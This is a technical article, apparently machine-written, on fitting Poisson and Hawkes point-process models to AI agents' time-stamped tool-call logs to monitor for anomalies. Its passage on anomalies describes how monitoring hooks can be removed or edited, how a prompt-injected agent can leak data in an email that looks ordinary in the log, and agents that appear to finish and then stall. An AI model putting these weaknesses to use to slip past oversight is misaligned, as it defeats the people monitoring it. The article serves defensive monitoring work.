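# Continuous-time event models for detecting anomalous behavior in AI agent action logs

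## AI agent action logs as sequences of timed events

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by taking a series of actions. The model only produces text, so it acts by writing requests in a fixed format, known as tool calls, for example to read a file, run a command or send an email. The software around the model (the agent's framework, or harness) runs the matching function and returns the result. An agent's action log is the time-stamped record of what it did, consisting mostly of tool calls.

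An AI agent's action log is a sequence of timed events, like the records that banks, employers and network operators have long kept of card payments, logins, file accesses and connections. Statisticians model such a record as a temporal point process, a probability model for the times, and often the types, of events in continuous time. An analyst fits the model to normal behavior and then looks for stretches of the record to which the model assigns low probability. Researchers have tried this for detecting payment fraud, data theft by employees and network intrusions. The same approach could monitor AI agents using the timing and type of their actions, even where nobody is allowed to read what the agent wrote. How well it works for agents depends first on what their logs contain and what produces the recorded times.

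### From a log to a list of events

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a failing invoice export and email the accountant once the export works. Here is an invented log of the job.

| Clock time | Tool call | Event (time, mark) |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02.1 | read the export's error log | (0.0, read) |
| 09:14:07.4 | read the configuration file | (5.3, read) |
| 09:14:07.4 | search the code for "invoice_total" | (5.3, search) |
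| 09:14:16.0 | edit the export script | (13.9, edit) |
| 09:14:22.3 | run the test suite | (20.2, shell) |
| 09:15:17.6 | edit the export script again | (75.5, edit) |
| 09:15:24.0 | run the test suite | (81.9, shell) |
| 09:18:31.5 | email the accountant | (269.4, email) |

The right-hand column is the input to an event model. Each event has a time, here in seconds from the first call, and a mark, which is whatever else the analyst keeps about the event. In this example the mark is the type of action, so the column omits the file names, the commands and the text of the email. The time, type and size of an action are its metadata, and the text of its arguments and results is its content.

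Choosing how specific to make the marks takes judgment. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) published a trace of 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, in their daily work. The trace contains 432,510 tool calls to more than 80 different tools, but the three most common tools make up over 80% of the calls in Claude Code and 95% in Codex. In both products, the most common tool runs shell commands. The mark "shell" covers both listing a folder and deleting a database, so for a coding agent much of the useful information is in the command line. A separate mark for every distinct command would be too specific, because most marks would occur only once or twice and a model could learn little from them.

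### What logs hold and where software captures them

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys 90 studies from 2024 to August 2026 and distinguishes two ways of capturing a log. Integrated instrumentation places recording code inside the agent's framework, where it runs whenever the model or a tool does. Boundary interception records from outside the framework, at a tool, at a gateway between agents and tools, or in the operating system. AgentSight, one of the surveyed systems, captures data from encrypted connections and the operating system's kernel without changing the agent's code.

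Most of the logging systems in the survey run inside the agent framework, where they have direct access to the agent's identity and task but cover only agents that run in that framework. A gateway covers every agent whose calls pass through it but captures less context, so someone has to work out afterwards which agent and task each call belonged to. Wang and colleagues found few systems that combine both approaches. They also found that logs commonly hold inputs, outputs and running times, while fewer hold the agent's reasoning or the permissions under which it acted. An event model does not use the reasoning, but without the permissions it cannot distinguish an authorized call from the same call made without authority.

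Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how the search and security software company logged the actions of Cursor, a coding agent it had given to hundreds of developers. Elastic had realized that it had no record of what the agent did on their laptops. Cursor can run an outside program at set points called hooks: when a session or sub-agent starts or stops, before and after a shell command, and when the agent reads or edits a file. Elastic attached a script of about 280 lines to these hooks. The script approves every action and writes one line per event, with the time, user, machine, session identifier, tool name, command line and file path. It leaves out file contents, prompts and the model's answers. In the first two months after the rollout in May 2026, Elastic collected over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users. File reads outnumbered shell commands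 by roughly four to one.

A single call can produce several events. A shell command can fire one hook before it runs, another afterwards, and a third that responds to any successful tool call. If an analyst feeds all three lines into a model, each action will seem to trigger more actions within moments, and the analyst may mistake this for self-excitation, the tendency of one event to raise the rate of further events. Keeping only one kind of line per call avoids the problem. The record can also be incomplete or altered, because a developer with administrator rights can remove the hooks or edit the script, and on a Mac the user can change the local file before it is sent. Elastic treats it as a signal when a machine stays active but its events stop.

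Claude Code can export its own telemetry, but according to Anthropic's documentation, its traces redact prompts, tool inputs and tool results by default, so an organization gets only metadata unless someone turns them on. Agent products also have no settled common format. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for software telemetry, defines common fields for the agent, the conversation and the kind of operation in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, but these conventions still have the status "Development". Even with a shared format, two logs can have the same structure but different meanings, as Wang and colleagues point out. Elastic also found that the data from hooks changes when vendors update their agents, and a renamed tool may look like a change in behavior to a monitor.

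### What a gap between two calls consists of

When an agent makes its calls one at a time, the time from the start of one call to the start of the next is a sum:

gap = running time of the first call + queueing at the model's server + generation of the next request + failed attempts and retries + waiting for human approval + overhead in the framework

In the invented log, 55.3 seconds pass between the first test run and the second edit. If the tests took 48 seconds, the model took about seven to read the results and write its request. The 187.5 seconds before the email include another test run, a few seconds of generation and more than two minutes of waiting for a person to approve the message. An event model given only start times cannot distinguish these causes of delay.

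Zhu and colleagues measured the largest parts separately. The last row of the table shows the wait for the user's next message, which falls between requests.

| Part of the time | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model generation | 5.7 s | 22.2 s | 1.4 min |
| Tool running time | 0.3 s | 13.6 s | 3.6 min |
| Waiting for the user | 1.4 min | 20.6 min | 13.9 h |

Studies disagree on whether the model or the tools take up more of an agent's running time. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) attributes 71–98% of running time on benchmarks to the model, and *JS²* (2026) gives a range from 60% on web search to almost 100% on short programming problems. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), which includes the time to start the agent and its container, the model accounts for only 40–45%. In the day-to-day work that Zhu and colleagues recorded, tools took about 60% of the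 time within a request. Much of the disagreement comes from the tasks, because tools in simple benchmarks return quickly, whereas a developer's agent starts builds and long test runs. In the *TraceLab* data, calls of more than a minute make up 4% of tool calls but 85% of tool time. A typical gap between events is therefore mostly model generation, while an unusually long one is mostly time spent waiting for a slow tool or an absent human, which is a problem for any detector that treats long gaps as a warning.

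Running time depends heavily on the tool. *AgentCgroup* reports averages below half a second for reading and editing files, four to six seconds for shell commands and about 18 seconds for sub-agents. An event's mark therefore helps to predict when the next event will come, which is a reason to model times and marks together. But running times can also vary widely within one type of tool. In a single run reported by *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), installing a software package took 171 times as long as the quickest text-editing command, though both were shell calls.

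Generation time varies with the length of the model's output, by up to thirtyfold within one run in the same work. It also varies with the length of the conversation so far. Zhu and colleagues found that Codex's median speed fell from about 43 tokens (word pieces) per second with short contexts to about 29 with long ones. Since the context grows as the agent works, the gaps between its actions tend to lengthen even if its behavior doesn't change.

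Load from other customers on the same servers also adds delay. At low load, generating tokens takes most of the model's time, but as more requests arrive at once, queueing becomes the main delay, according to *JS²*. Requests that run together also slow each other down. In an experiment in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, a short request took 8.0 milliseconds per token when the server handled it alone and 14.4 when it shared the server with two very long requests. The agent's own log doesn't record those other requests.

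Frameworks also add pauses when they retry failed model requests or summarize a conversation that has grown too long. Summarizing, called compaction, took 156 seconds on average in the production data of *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*. Claude Code's traces list each retry and separate the wait for a permission decision from the execution of the tool, according to Anthropic's documentation. Its event stream also distinguishes calls that a person approved from those that went through automatically, as Spencer Niemi writes on Elastic's website. Other logs lack this detail, so the analyst has to guess. For Codex, Zhu and colleagues subtracted the running time that the tool runner reported from the full span of each call, which left 18.6% of the total span unaccounted for. The remainder was 0.13 seconds for the median call but ten seconds at the 99th percentile, and they suspect that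 approvals of shell commands explain the long tail.

An analyst who has these separate timings can subtract tool time and approval time and model the remaining time, which reflects the agent's own behavior more closely but still depends on the state of the servers.

### Ties, sub-agents and the boundaries of a session

A language model can call several tools at once. In the *TraceLab* data, a step (one run of the model and the calls it produces) averages 1.2 calls, with four at the 99th percentile. The two events at 5.3 seconds in the invented log come from one step. They reflect one decision, but an event model that treats them as separate will count them as a small burst. Standard point processes also give zero probability to two events at the same instant, so the analyst must handle ties before fitting one.

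Coarse clocks also create ties. Elastic's sample entry records time in whole seconds, but the median tool call in *TraceLab* lasts 0.3 seconds, so a call of that length will start and end within the same clock second about seven times out of ten. One remedy is to spread tied events randomly over the second, but this invents an order. Another is to merge them into a single event with a compound mark, but this changes the event count. A sequence number in the log, which Claude Code's telemetry includes according to Niemi, is better because it preserves the order of tied events.

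Sub-agents complicate the record further. An agent may hand part of its task to a second agent, which makes its own calls while the first one waits or continues working. In Claude Code's traces, the sub-agent's calls nest under the call that started it, which preserves the chain of delegation. The session identifier alone would not be enough to recover this structure because, as Anthropic notes, several separate queries to one session appear under it as a single timeline. If an analyst flattens the nesting and both agents act every ten seconds, the start of the sub-agent looks like a sudden doubling of the rate. Separate streams avoid this, but the parent's stream may then contain no events while the sub-agent works.

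Session boundaries are also not obvious. The median session in *TraceLab* contains one user request and 25 tool calls and lasts about five minutes, but at the 99th percentile, sessions stay open for 206 hours. Waiting for the user makes up 92% of all session time. In larger-scale production data covering 35,037 coding sessions in one day, *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* also found that the median session was executing anything for only 20% of its lifetime. Most of the idle intervals lasted between one and ten minutes, and some lasted overnight.

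A session identifier may thus cover a week of unrelated tasks. The useful unit for monitoring is the run of events from one task or one period of work, and the analyst needs a rule to find it. The analyst can split the log at each new user request if the log records those requests, or at least a signal that the agent has finished, such as Cursor's "stop" hook. Splitting after a fixed period of silence works on any log but is cruder. A five-minute threshold would split many tasks during an approval, while a threshold of several hours would join unrelated tasks.

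### How agents perceive time

The timing of people's actions depends partly on their sense of time passing. For example, they hurry before a deadline. A language model has no internal clock and can only infer the time from text, and early evidence suggested that models did this badly. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks and then timed them. The median estimate was 6.1 times too high for GPT-5 and 3.6 times too high for GPT-4o. The models finished the work in seconds but gave estimates that would suit a person. Even after completing tasks that had taken eight seconds, GPT-4o estimated that they had taken 42.

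*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tested whether agents act on elapsed time. Each test conversation ended with a question about something the agent had looked up earlier, and human raters judged whether enough time had passed to look it up again. None of the 18 models scored above 65%, where guessing would score 50%, even with a timestamp on every message. The models made more tool calls as conversations got longer, with or without timestamps, which suggests that they used the number of turns as a rough substitute for time.

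Newer models estimate durations better than older ones, but they still lack an internal clock and rely on timestamps. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 on 222 tasks. Their forecasts of how long a task would take were still mostly too high, and were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8. Their estimates after a task were close to the true duration when the session contained timestamps. Without any time cues, Sol's typical error grew from a factor of 1.07 to 5.4, and the other two models' errors reached a factor of about 2.6.

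Some agents can also control their own timing. When told to work for a set period, Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time, compared with 39% for Sol and 4% for Fable. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify, it appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up, and in 74 it went back over earlier work. Such runs appear in an action log as sleep commands, clock checks and repeated reads. A metadata log does not contain the prompt, so it lacks the instruction that explains these actions.

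Agents also respond faster than people. In the *TraceLab* data, the model's median turn took 5.7 seconds and the user's took 1.4 minutes, although the user's time includes reading and anything else people do between messages. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (Miao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), language models played the correspondents in two real email archives, from the company Enron and the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body. The simulated correspondents wrote too many messages when they were woken at fixed intervals. When the models chose when to check their mail next, they missed the daily rhythm of the real archive. The error in the strength of the 24-hour cycle was 0.36, compared with 0.15 when the times came from a statistical model fitted to the real data. A baseline built on human habits will therefore need changes to fit agents. However, agents that wait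 for instructions follow the working hours of the people who instruct them, so their logs still show human rhythms.

### Intensity and the Poisson process

The central quantity in an event model is the intensity: the expected rate of events at a given moment, given everything that has happened before it. If $H_t$ stands for the history of all events before time $t$, the intensity is

$$\lambda(t) = \lim_{\Delta \to 0} \frac{P(\text{an event between } t \text{ and } t+\Delta \mid H_t)}{\Delta}$$

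The intensity at time $t$ is the chance of an event in a very short interval after $t$, divided by the length of the interval, in the limit as the interval shrinks to zero. With an intensity of 0.1 per second, the chance of an event within the next hundredth of a second is about one in a thousand. If events are marked by type of action, each type has its own intensity, and these add up to the total intensity.

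The simplest model, the homogeneous Poisson process, keeps the intensity at a constant $\lambda$ regardless of the time or past events. The number of events in a period of length $T$ follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda T$. The gaps between events are independent and follow an exponential distribution with mean $1/\lambda$, so the chance that a gap exceeds $g$ is $e^{-\lambda g}$. The process is memoryless, so after thirty seconds without an event, the expected wait for the next one is still $1/\lambda$.

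The invented log has seven gaps in 269.4 seconds, with a mean of 38.5 seconds and a rate of about 0.026 events per second. Under a Poisson process with that rate, a gap of 187.5 seconds or more has a probability of $e^{-4.87}$, or about 0.8%. A monitor built on this model would rank the pause before the email as the most anomalous part of the session, even though only a test run and a slow approval caused it.

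Times in real agent logs are more spread out than the Poisson model predicts. Under that model the times between events follow an exponential distribution, in which the 90th percentile is always 3.3 times the median and the 99th percentile 6.6 times. In the *TraceLab* table, these ratios are about 4 and 15 for model generation, 45 and 720 for tool running times, and 15 and 600 for the user's waits. Events in such a record come in dense runs separated by long silences, which a constant rate cannot reproduce. One improvement is to vary the base rate by hour of the week, as Miao and colleagues do with 168 separate rates. Another is to use a Hawkes process, in which past events raise the intensity for a while.

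### Anomalies, attacks and measures of detection

Security software commonly detects attacks by matching known patterns. For example, one of the searches Elastic runs on its agent logs finds only commands that download a script from the internet and immediately execute it. Anomaly detection instead fits a model of normal behavior, called a baseline, and flags whatever departs from it far enough. In Elastic's example, if agents on a machine normally read files containing credentials about four times a day, then twenty such reads in an hour, outside the folder they are working in, are worth investigating. This method doesn't require anyone to describe the attack in advance, but it does require knowing what behavior is normal.

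An anomaly can be harmless. The twenty reads may come from a developer moving a project to a new server. A compaction, a large software installation or a busy model provider will also disrupt the timing of a harmless agent's actions. Harmful actions can also look ordinary. An agent that follows instructions hidden in a web page may leak a customer list in one email, sent at a usual time after a usual series of calls. The last event in the invented log would still be (269.4, email) if the email had gone to a thief.

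Researchers judge a detector by counting its hits and errors on sessions they already know to be good or bad. Suppose a company has 10,000 sessions, 10 of which are bad, and its detector flags 108 sessions.

| | Bad sessions | Normal sessions | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 100 | 108 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 9,890 | 9,892 |
| All | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of bad sessions that the detector flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of normal sessions that it flags, here 100 of 9,990, or about 1%. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are bad, here 8 of 108, or about 7%. Precision is low because the base rate, the share of all sessions that are bad, is only one in a thousand. If 1,000 of the 10,000 sessions were bad, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 90%. Precision measured on a test set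 in which half the sessions are attacks will therefore be much higher than precision in ordinary use.

All these figures depend on the threshold the operator sets. Most detectors give each session a score, and a lower threshold catches more bad sessions but raises more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a random bad session scores higher than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. It does not depend on the base rate. A detector with a high AUROC can still fail at the thresholds that matter. If every bad session scored higher than exactly 95% of the normal ones, the AUROC would be 0.95, but a threshold that flags only 1% of normal sessions would catch none of the bad ones.

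## Self-exciting models of a single stream of actions

Alan Hawkes introduced the Hawkes process in 1971. In it, each event temporarily raises the intensity, and seismologists soon used it to model aftershocks. Its uses in finance may explain its popularity over the past twenty years, according to *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (Laub, Lee and colleagues, 2024). The process seems to suit an AI agent's actions, since a failed test leads to an edit and the edit leads to another test.

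### The Hawkes intensity

In its most common form, the intensity of a Hawkes process is

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_i < t} n\beta\, e^{-\beta (t - t_i)}$$

The background rate $\mu$ is the rate at which events arrive regardless of earlier ones. The sum runs over the times $t_i$ of all earlier events. Each event immediately raises the intensity by $n\beta$, and this increase decays at the rate $\beta$, so 37% of it remains after a time of $1/\beta$. The extra intensity from one event, integrated over all later times, is the branching ratio $n$, the average number of events that one event directly triggers.

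Suppose an agent has a background rate of 0.2 calls per minute, a branching ratio of 0.6 and a decay rate of 1 per minute. Each call then adds 0.6 to the intensity. The table shows how the intensity changes with calls at 0, 0.5 and 1 minute.

| Time of call (minutes) | Intensity just before | Intensity just after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 1.38 |

The last value is $0.2 + 0.6\,(1 + e^{-0.5} + e^{-1})$, about seven times the background rate. Without further calls, the intensity falls to 0.64 after one minute and 0.21 after five.

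The kernel is the function that describes how an event's influence fades. Earthquake models use a power law, which fades much more slowly than the exponential kernel used here. The exponential is the usual choice because it makes the computations far easier.

### Parents and offspring

A Hawkes process can also be described as a set of family trees. Background events arrive as a Poisson process with rate $\mu$. Each one produces a Poisson-distributed number of offspring with mean $n$, and the kernel determines how soon they arrive. The offspring produce offspring of their own in the same way. The log lists all these events in time order but does not record which event produced which.

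In the example, a background call directly triggers 0.6 calls on average, these trigger 0.36 more, and so on, so the average family has $1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + \dots = 1/(1-n) = 2.5$ members. Since 0.2 new families start per minute, the long-run rate is $\mu/(1-n) = 0.5$ calls per minute. The branching ratio is also the share of all calls that earlier calls triggered, here 60%.

The log doesn't record parents, but the model gives each earlier event a probability of being a later event's parent. Lima (2023) explains in *Hawkes Processes Modeling, Inference, and Control* that this probability is the earlier event's share of the intensity at the time of the later event. The call at 1 minute has a 46% chance of being the offspring of the call at 0.5 minutes, a 28% chance of being the offspring of the call at 0, and a 26% chance of being a background call.

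Because events come in families, counts vary much more than under a Poisson process. Over a long period of length $T$, the variance of the count is about $\mu T/(1-n)^3$, according to Laub, Taimre and Pollett (2015). In the example, the agent averages 30 calls an hour with a standard deviation of 13.7, compared with 5.5 for a Poisson process with the same mean. An hour with 47 or more calls would be rare under the Poisson process but would occur roughly one hour in ten under the Hawkes process. A monitor that does not account for self-excitation will therefore raise many false alarms over ordinary bursts.

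The long-run formula holds only when $n$ is below 1. At 1 or above, each event triggers at least one more on average, so the expected rate keeps growing. Analysts often rule this case out when they fit the model, but Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, notes that the process still produces a finite number of events in any finite period. The branching ratio could rise above 1 for part of a session, for example while an agent launches sub-agents that launch more sub-agents. Sornette simulated records with a ratio of 0.65 and inserted an episode with a ratio of 1.35. A model with a constant ratio gave a median estimate of 0.96, although the time average was 0.79, so a short runaway episode looked like a process permanently close to 1.

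### Fitting the model to a log

The standard way to estimate the three parameters is to choose the values that make the recorded times most probable. For a record of length $T$, the logarithm of the likelihood is

$$\ell = \sum_i \log \lambda(t_i) - \int_0^T \lambda(t)\,dt$$

The sum rewards a high intensity at the moments when events occurred. The integral is a penalty for high intensity in general, so a model cannot score well by predicting events all the time. With the exponential kernel, the integral has a simple form:

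$$\int_0^T \lambda(t)\,dt = \mu T + n \sum_i \left(1 - e^{-\beta(T - t_i)}\right)$$

We treat the call at 0 as given, since it starts the clock, and stop the record at 1 minute. The two later calls contribute $\log 0.56 + \log 0.78 = -0.82$, and the integral is 0.82, so the log-likelihood is −1.63. A Poisson process with the same long-run rate of 0.5 per minute gives −1.89. The observed call times are therefore about 1.3 times as probable under the Hawkes process as under the Poisson process. Two calls provide only weak evidence, but the log-likelihood differences add up over thousands of calls.

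Calculated directly, the intensity at each event requires a sum over all earlier events. A session of 1,000 calls has nearly 500,000 pairs, and the fitting program may evaluate the likelihood thousands of times. The exponential kernel avoids this, because all past events fade at the same rate and one number can carry their combined influence from one event to the next. If $A_i$ is the sum of the faded influences at event $i$, then

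$$A_1 = 0, \qquad A_i = e^{-\beta(t_i - t_{i-1})}\,(1 + A_{i-1}), \qquad \lambda(t_i) = \mu + n\beta A_i$$

In the example, $A_2 = e^{-0.5} = 0.607$ and $A_3 = 0.607 \times 1.607 = 0.974$, which gives the intensity of 0.78 just before the call at 1 minute. Computation now grows in proportion to the number of events instead of its square. A live monitor can also store just the time of the latest event and one running value instead of the whole history.

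The estimates are biased in small samples, and the fitting program can stop at a local optimum, as Laub and colleagues warn. Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, note that some events have parents from before the record starts, and others have offspring after it ends. Both effects lower the estimated branching ratio.

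Agent sessions are short enough for this to matter. The median coding session has 10 tool calls in the production trace of *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) and 25 in *TraceLab*. An analyst would have to fit one model to many sessions, summing their log-likelihoods and resetting $A$ to zero at the start of each. The fitted model describes a typical session and may not suit any particular task.

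### Which type of action triggers which

So far the model ignores what the agent did. One way to include the type of action is to give each type $m$ its own intensity:

$$\lambda_m(t) = \mu\,\delta_m + \sum_{t_i < t} n\beta\, e^{-\beta(t - t_i)}\, \gamma_{m_i \to m}$$

Here $\delta_m$ is the share of background events that have type $m$. The triggering probability $\gamma_{m_i \to m}$ is the chance that an event triggered by one of type $m_i$ has type $m$. Suppose the call at 1 minute in the example was an edit, and that 70% of the calls triggered by edits are shell commands, 20% are reads and 10% are further edits. The edit still adds 0.6 to the total intensity, of which 0.42 goes to shell commands, 0.12 to reads and 0.06 to edits. An email at that moment would be more surprising than a test run, even though the total rate is the same.

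In this version, every type of event triggers the same number of offspring. A more flexible version has a separate branching ratio for each pair of types, so an edit can trigger more calls than an email does. It needs 100 ratios for ten types and about 6,400 for the roughly 80 tools in *TraceLab*. The same mathematics can describe [excitation between agents or machines](#), each with its own stream.

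The types need not be tool names. In *Hawkes Processes in Large-Scale Service Systems*, Göbbels (2023) fitted a marked Hawkes process to warnings and outages in the bank ING's computer systems. Göbbels converted the text of each message into a vector and grouped similar messages. Each mark combined a message's group with its kind and the part of the system it came from. The same procedure could sort an agent's shell commands into types such as test runs, installations and deletions, if the monitor is allowed to read the command line.

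A user's request can also be a mark, which helps because the mix of tool calls changes as the agent works on the request. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions with nearly two million tool calls, agents often begin by searching for files, reading them and checking the project's history. A model that marks user requests can learn that they trigger reads and searches.

### A test on e-commerce fraud

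In *A point process model for rare event detection*, Narayanan, Maple and Hooper (2022) tested a marked Hawkes process on a public dataset of real online payments. The mark is whether a transaction is normal or fraudulent, and the triggering probabilities depend on which of five product types the customer is buying. They trained the model on 14 days of data, with about 39,000 transactions, of which 4.2% were fraudulent, and tested it on the next 14 days.

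The classifier takes the time of a new transaction as given and calculates the probability that the transaction is fraudulent, rather than looking for unusual times. This probability is the intensity of fraud at that moment divided by the total intensity, so it rises after recent fraud. The table shows the estimated triggering probabilities.

| Product type of the new transaction | Normal transaction triggers fraud | Fraud triggers fraud |
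|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9% | 100% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 73% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 100% |
| 4 | 5.8% | 100% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 6.5% |

For four of the products, fraud mostly triggers more fraud. The values of exactly 100% should not be taken literally, because they lie at the edge of the allowed range and their confidence intervals have zero width. The 73% for product 2 is also uncertain, with an interval from 37% to 93%.

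Narayanan and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is about equal to the base rate for random guessing. Logistic regression scored 0.19 using eight features, including the amount, the type of card and the days since the last transaction. The Hawkes classifier scored higher using only the time and the product type. Averaging the two models' probabilities did better than either model alone, which suggests that they detect different patterns.

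However, the Hawkes classifier used the fraud labels of earlier transactions, which the logistic regression lacked. A fairer comparison would give the regression a count of recent frauds. The need for labels also limits practical use. At the estimated decay rate, a transaction's influence halves about every 2.6 minutes, so a bank would have to recognize a fraud within minutes for its label to help detect the next one. A company monitoring agents rarely has labeled violations at all, let alone within minutes. It can instead fit the model to normal sessions and look for departures from them, but this study didn't test that approach.

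It is also unclear whether one fraud triggers another. The data pool all customers' transactions, about two per minute, so a fraud and the one that supposedly triggered it may involve different cards and different people. A criminal working through a list of stolen cards would produce the same pattern.

### Background rates that follow the clock

A Hawkes process can reflect the working hours of the people who instruct an agent if the constant $\mu$ is replaced by a function $\mu(t)$ that repeats every week. Miao and colleagues used such a process to time the actions of their simulated email correspondents. Their model combines daily and weekly cycles with self-excitation, and they set the decay rate from the median gap between emails in the real archive. The same model could also serve as a baseline for monitoring.

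Estimating a separate rate for every hour of the week takes a lot of data. Price-Williams and Heard (2017), in *Statistical Modelling of Computer Network Traffic Event Times*, reduced the number of parameters by assuming that activity follows the same pattern every day and that the days of the week differ only in volume. A search algorithm divides the day into periods with a constant rate, adding a boundary only when it improves the fit enough. One multiplier for each day of the week then adjusts the rate. In their model, the seasonal pattern scales the self-excitation as well as the background rate. An event's influence fades as expected activity accumulates, so it lasts longer in clock time at night than during the working day.

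A weekly pattern cannot capture irregular changes in activity. Filimonov and Sornette examined trading in futures on the S&P 500 stock index, which is usually heavy at the open and close and light at lunchtime. On September 18, 2007, an unexpected interest rate decision by the Federal Reserve caused a sudden burst of trading. A model with only the average daily pattern would attribute much of this burst to earlier trades triggering later ones. Similarly, if a software failure leads fifty developers to start their agents at once, a model with only a weekly pattern may attribute the resulting calls to earlier calls triggering later ones.

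Such errors can be large. Filimonov and Sornette simulated a Poisson process for each trading day, with a rate taken from the real number of events that day. The true branching ratio was zero, because no event triggered any other. Yet when they joined the days into two-month records and fitted a Hawkes process, the estimate was close to 1 over most of a 14-year period. They also joined two simulated records that had the same branching ratio of 0.5 but background rates that differed by 40%, and the estimate rose to 0.9.

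The usual check of the model's fit integrates the intensity from each event to the next. These rescaled gaps follow a standard exponential distribution if the model is right. In the simulated Poisson data, they looked correct even though the estimated branching ratio was completely wrong, so a good fit on agent logs would not prove that one call triggers another.

### A test on network traffic

Price-Williams and Heard compared four self-exciting models of the connections from one computer at Imperial College London to one internet server. They fitted each model to two weeks of data and checked it on the next two. All past events add to the intensity in the two Hawkes models, while only the time since the latest event matters in the two Wold models. Each type has one version in which an event's influence decays exponentially and one in which it falls in steps.

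The table shows the largest difference between the distribution of the rescaled gaps and the distribution expected from a correct model, so zero would be a perfect fit.

| Model | With daily and weekly pattern | Without |
|---|---|---|
| No self-excitation | 0.668 | 0.799 |
| Wold, exponential | 0.228 | 0.289 |
| Hawkes, exponential | 0.137 | 0.149 |
| Wold, steps | 0.101 | 0.092 |
| Hawkes, single step | 0.415 | 0.267 |

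Self-excitation improved the fit much more than the daily and weekly pattern did. Once a model included self-excitation, adding the pattern helped little and sometimes made the fit worse. Price-Williams and Heard explain that self-excitation can make up for a missing pattern, because busy hours contain more events to raise the intensity. The same effect distorted the model's estimates in Filimonov and Sornette's simulations. It is harmless for predicting the next event, but it means that the estimated branching ratio no longer measures triggering alone.

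The best model was the Wold process with steps. Its advantage over the exponential Hawkes process was small and may come from its greater flexibility, since the number of steps depends on the data. The Hawkes process with steps had only one step, because estimating more was too complex. All these results come from a single connection between two machines, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

The second, much larger dataset contained login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, with times recorded in whole seconds. Many events shared the same second, so Price-Williams and Heard adapted the best model to discrete time to allow this. They fitted it separately for 3,119 users, with 28 days of data for fitting and 62 for testing. For most users the model fitted far better than a constant rate, but for some it fitted badly, perhaps because their behavior had changed. They did not run the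 other three forms on these data.

Both comparisons concern human activity, and they measure how well a model describes normal activity, not how well it detects attacks. In the Los Alamos data, Price-Williams and Heard kept only events linked to a user at the computer, because some automated event types have strong periodic patterns. An agent that checks a job's status every thirty seconds produces this kind of regular timing, which self-excitation doesn't explain.

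### Where an agent's bursts come from

A burst of calls in an agent's log can have at least three explanations. One call may cause the next, as when an error message prompts a new search. The calls may be parts of a plan the model made before the first call. Or something outside the agent may have caused them all, such as a user's request or the end of a delay on the model's server.

Much agent activity follows from earlier activity and not directly from users. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* reports that in one research application, the software itself issued over 89% of the model calls. Treating the users' calls as background events and the rest as offspring gives a branching ratio of about 0.89 and an average family of nine calls. But a Hawkes process with this ratio also predicts that 41% of background calls have no offspring, while a few have very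 large families. An application that follows a similar research plan for every question would produce families much closer in size.

Planned work also has structure that a family tree cannot represent. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* describes how one request unfolds into chains, branches, loops and parallel sub-tasks. If four file reads from a single step start a few milliseconds apart, a Hawkes process will attribute the later reads partly to the earlier ones, although none triggers the others.

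Batching in the logging software can add more false triggering. Stock exchanges send updates in packets, so many trades arrive with nearly identical times. Filimonov and Sornette simulated independent events at an average of seven per second, grouped them into one-second packets and spread each packet's events over one millisecond. The estimated branching ratio was 0.856, although the true value was zero. Spreading the events over the full second removed most of this error. An analyst who breaks ties in an agent's log therefore needs to know how long the logging software holds events before timestamping them.

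The timing of events can help separate triggering from an outside cause, because offspring follow their parents at intervals set by the kernel, while events with an outside cause arrive independently of earlier ones. The total rate of events is not enough, because a rise in either the background rate or the branching ratio can produce the same burst. Sornette tested a method based on timing on simulated records, each 40 times as long as the memory time $1/\beta$. When the branching ratio rose to 1.35, the method correctly detected a rise above 1 in 71% of records. When the background rate rose fivefold instead, the method falsely detected a branching ratio above 1 in 0.5% of records.

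These results depend on knowing the memory time. In a simpler version of the method that considered only a change in the branching ratio, assuming twice the true memory time increased false reports from 4% to 34%. Agents have no single memory time, since a file read takes a fraction of a second and a test run can take minutes. Slow triggering is a particular problem because it resembles a change in the background rate. *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory* (2026) proves that this resemblance limits how precisely any method can estimate the branching ratio.

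The method also needs enough events. By Sornette's formula, a monitor needs about 56 events during the episode for an even chance of detecting a branching ratio of 1.35, and about 2,000 for a ratio of 1.05. Most agent sessions have fewer than 56 calls. A monitor could detect a long runaway loop this way, but not a brief one.

A Hawkes process can be a useful baseline for predicting the next call even if earlier calls do not actually trigger later ones, provided that agents keep working in the same way. The true cause of a burst matters when conditions change. If a new version of an agent requests eight reads at once instead of four, the estimated branching ratio will rise even though nothing is out of control.

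### Actions that suppress other actions

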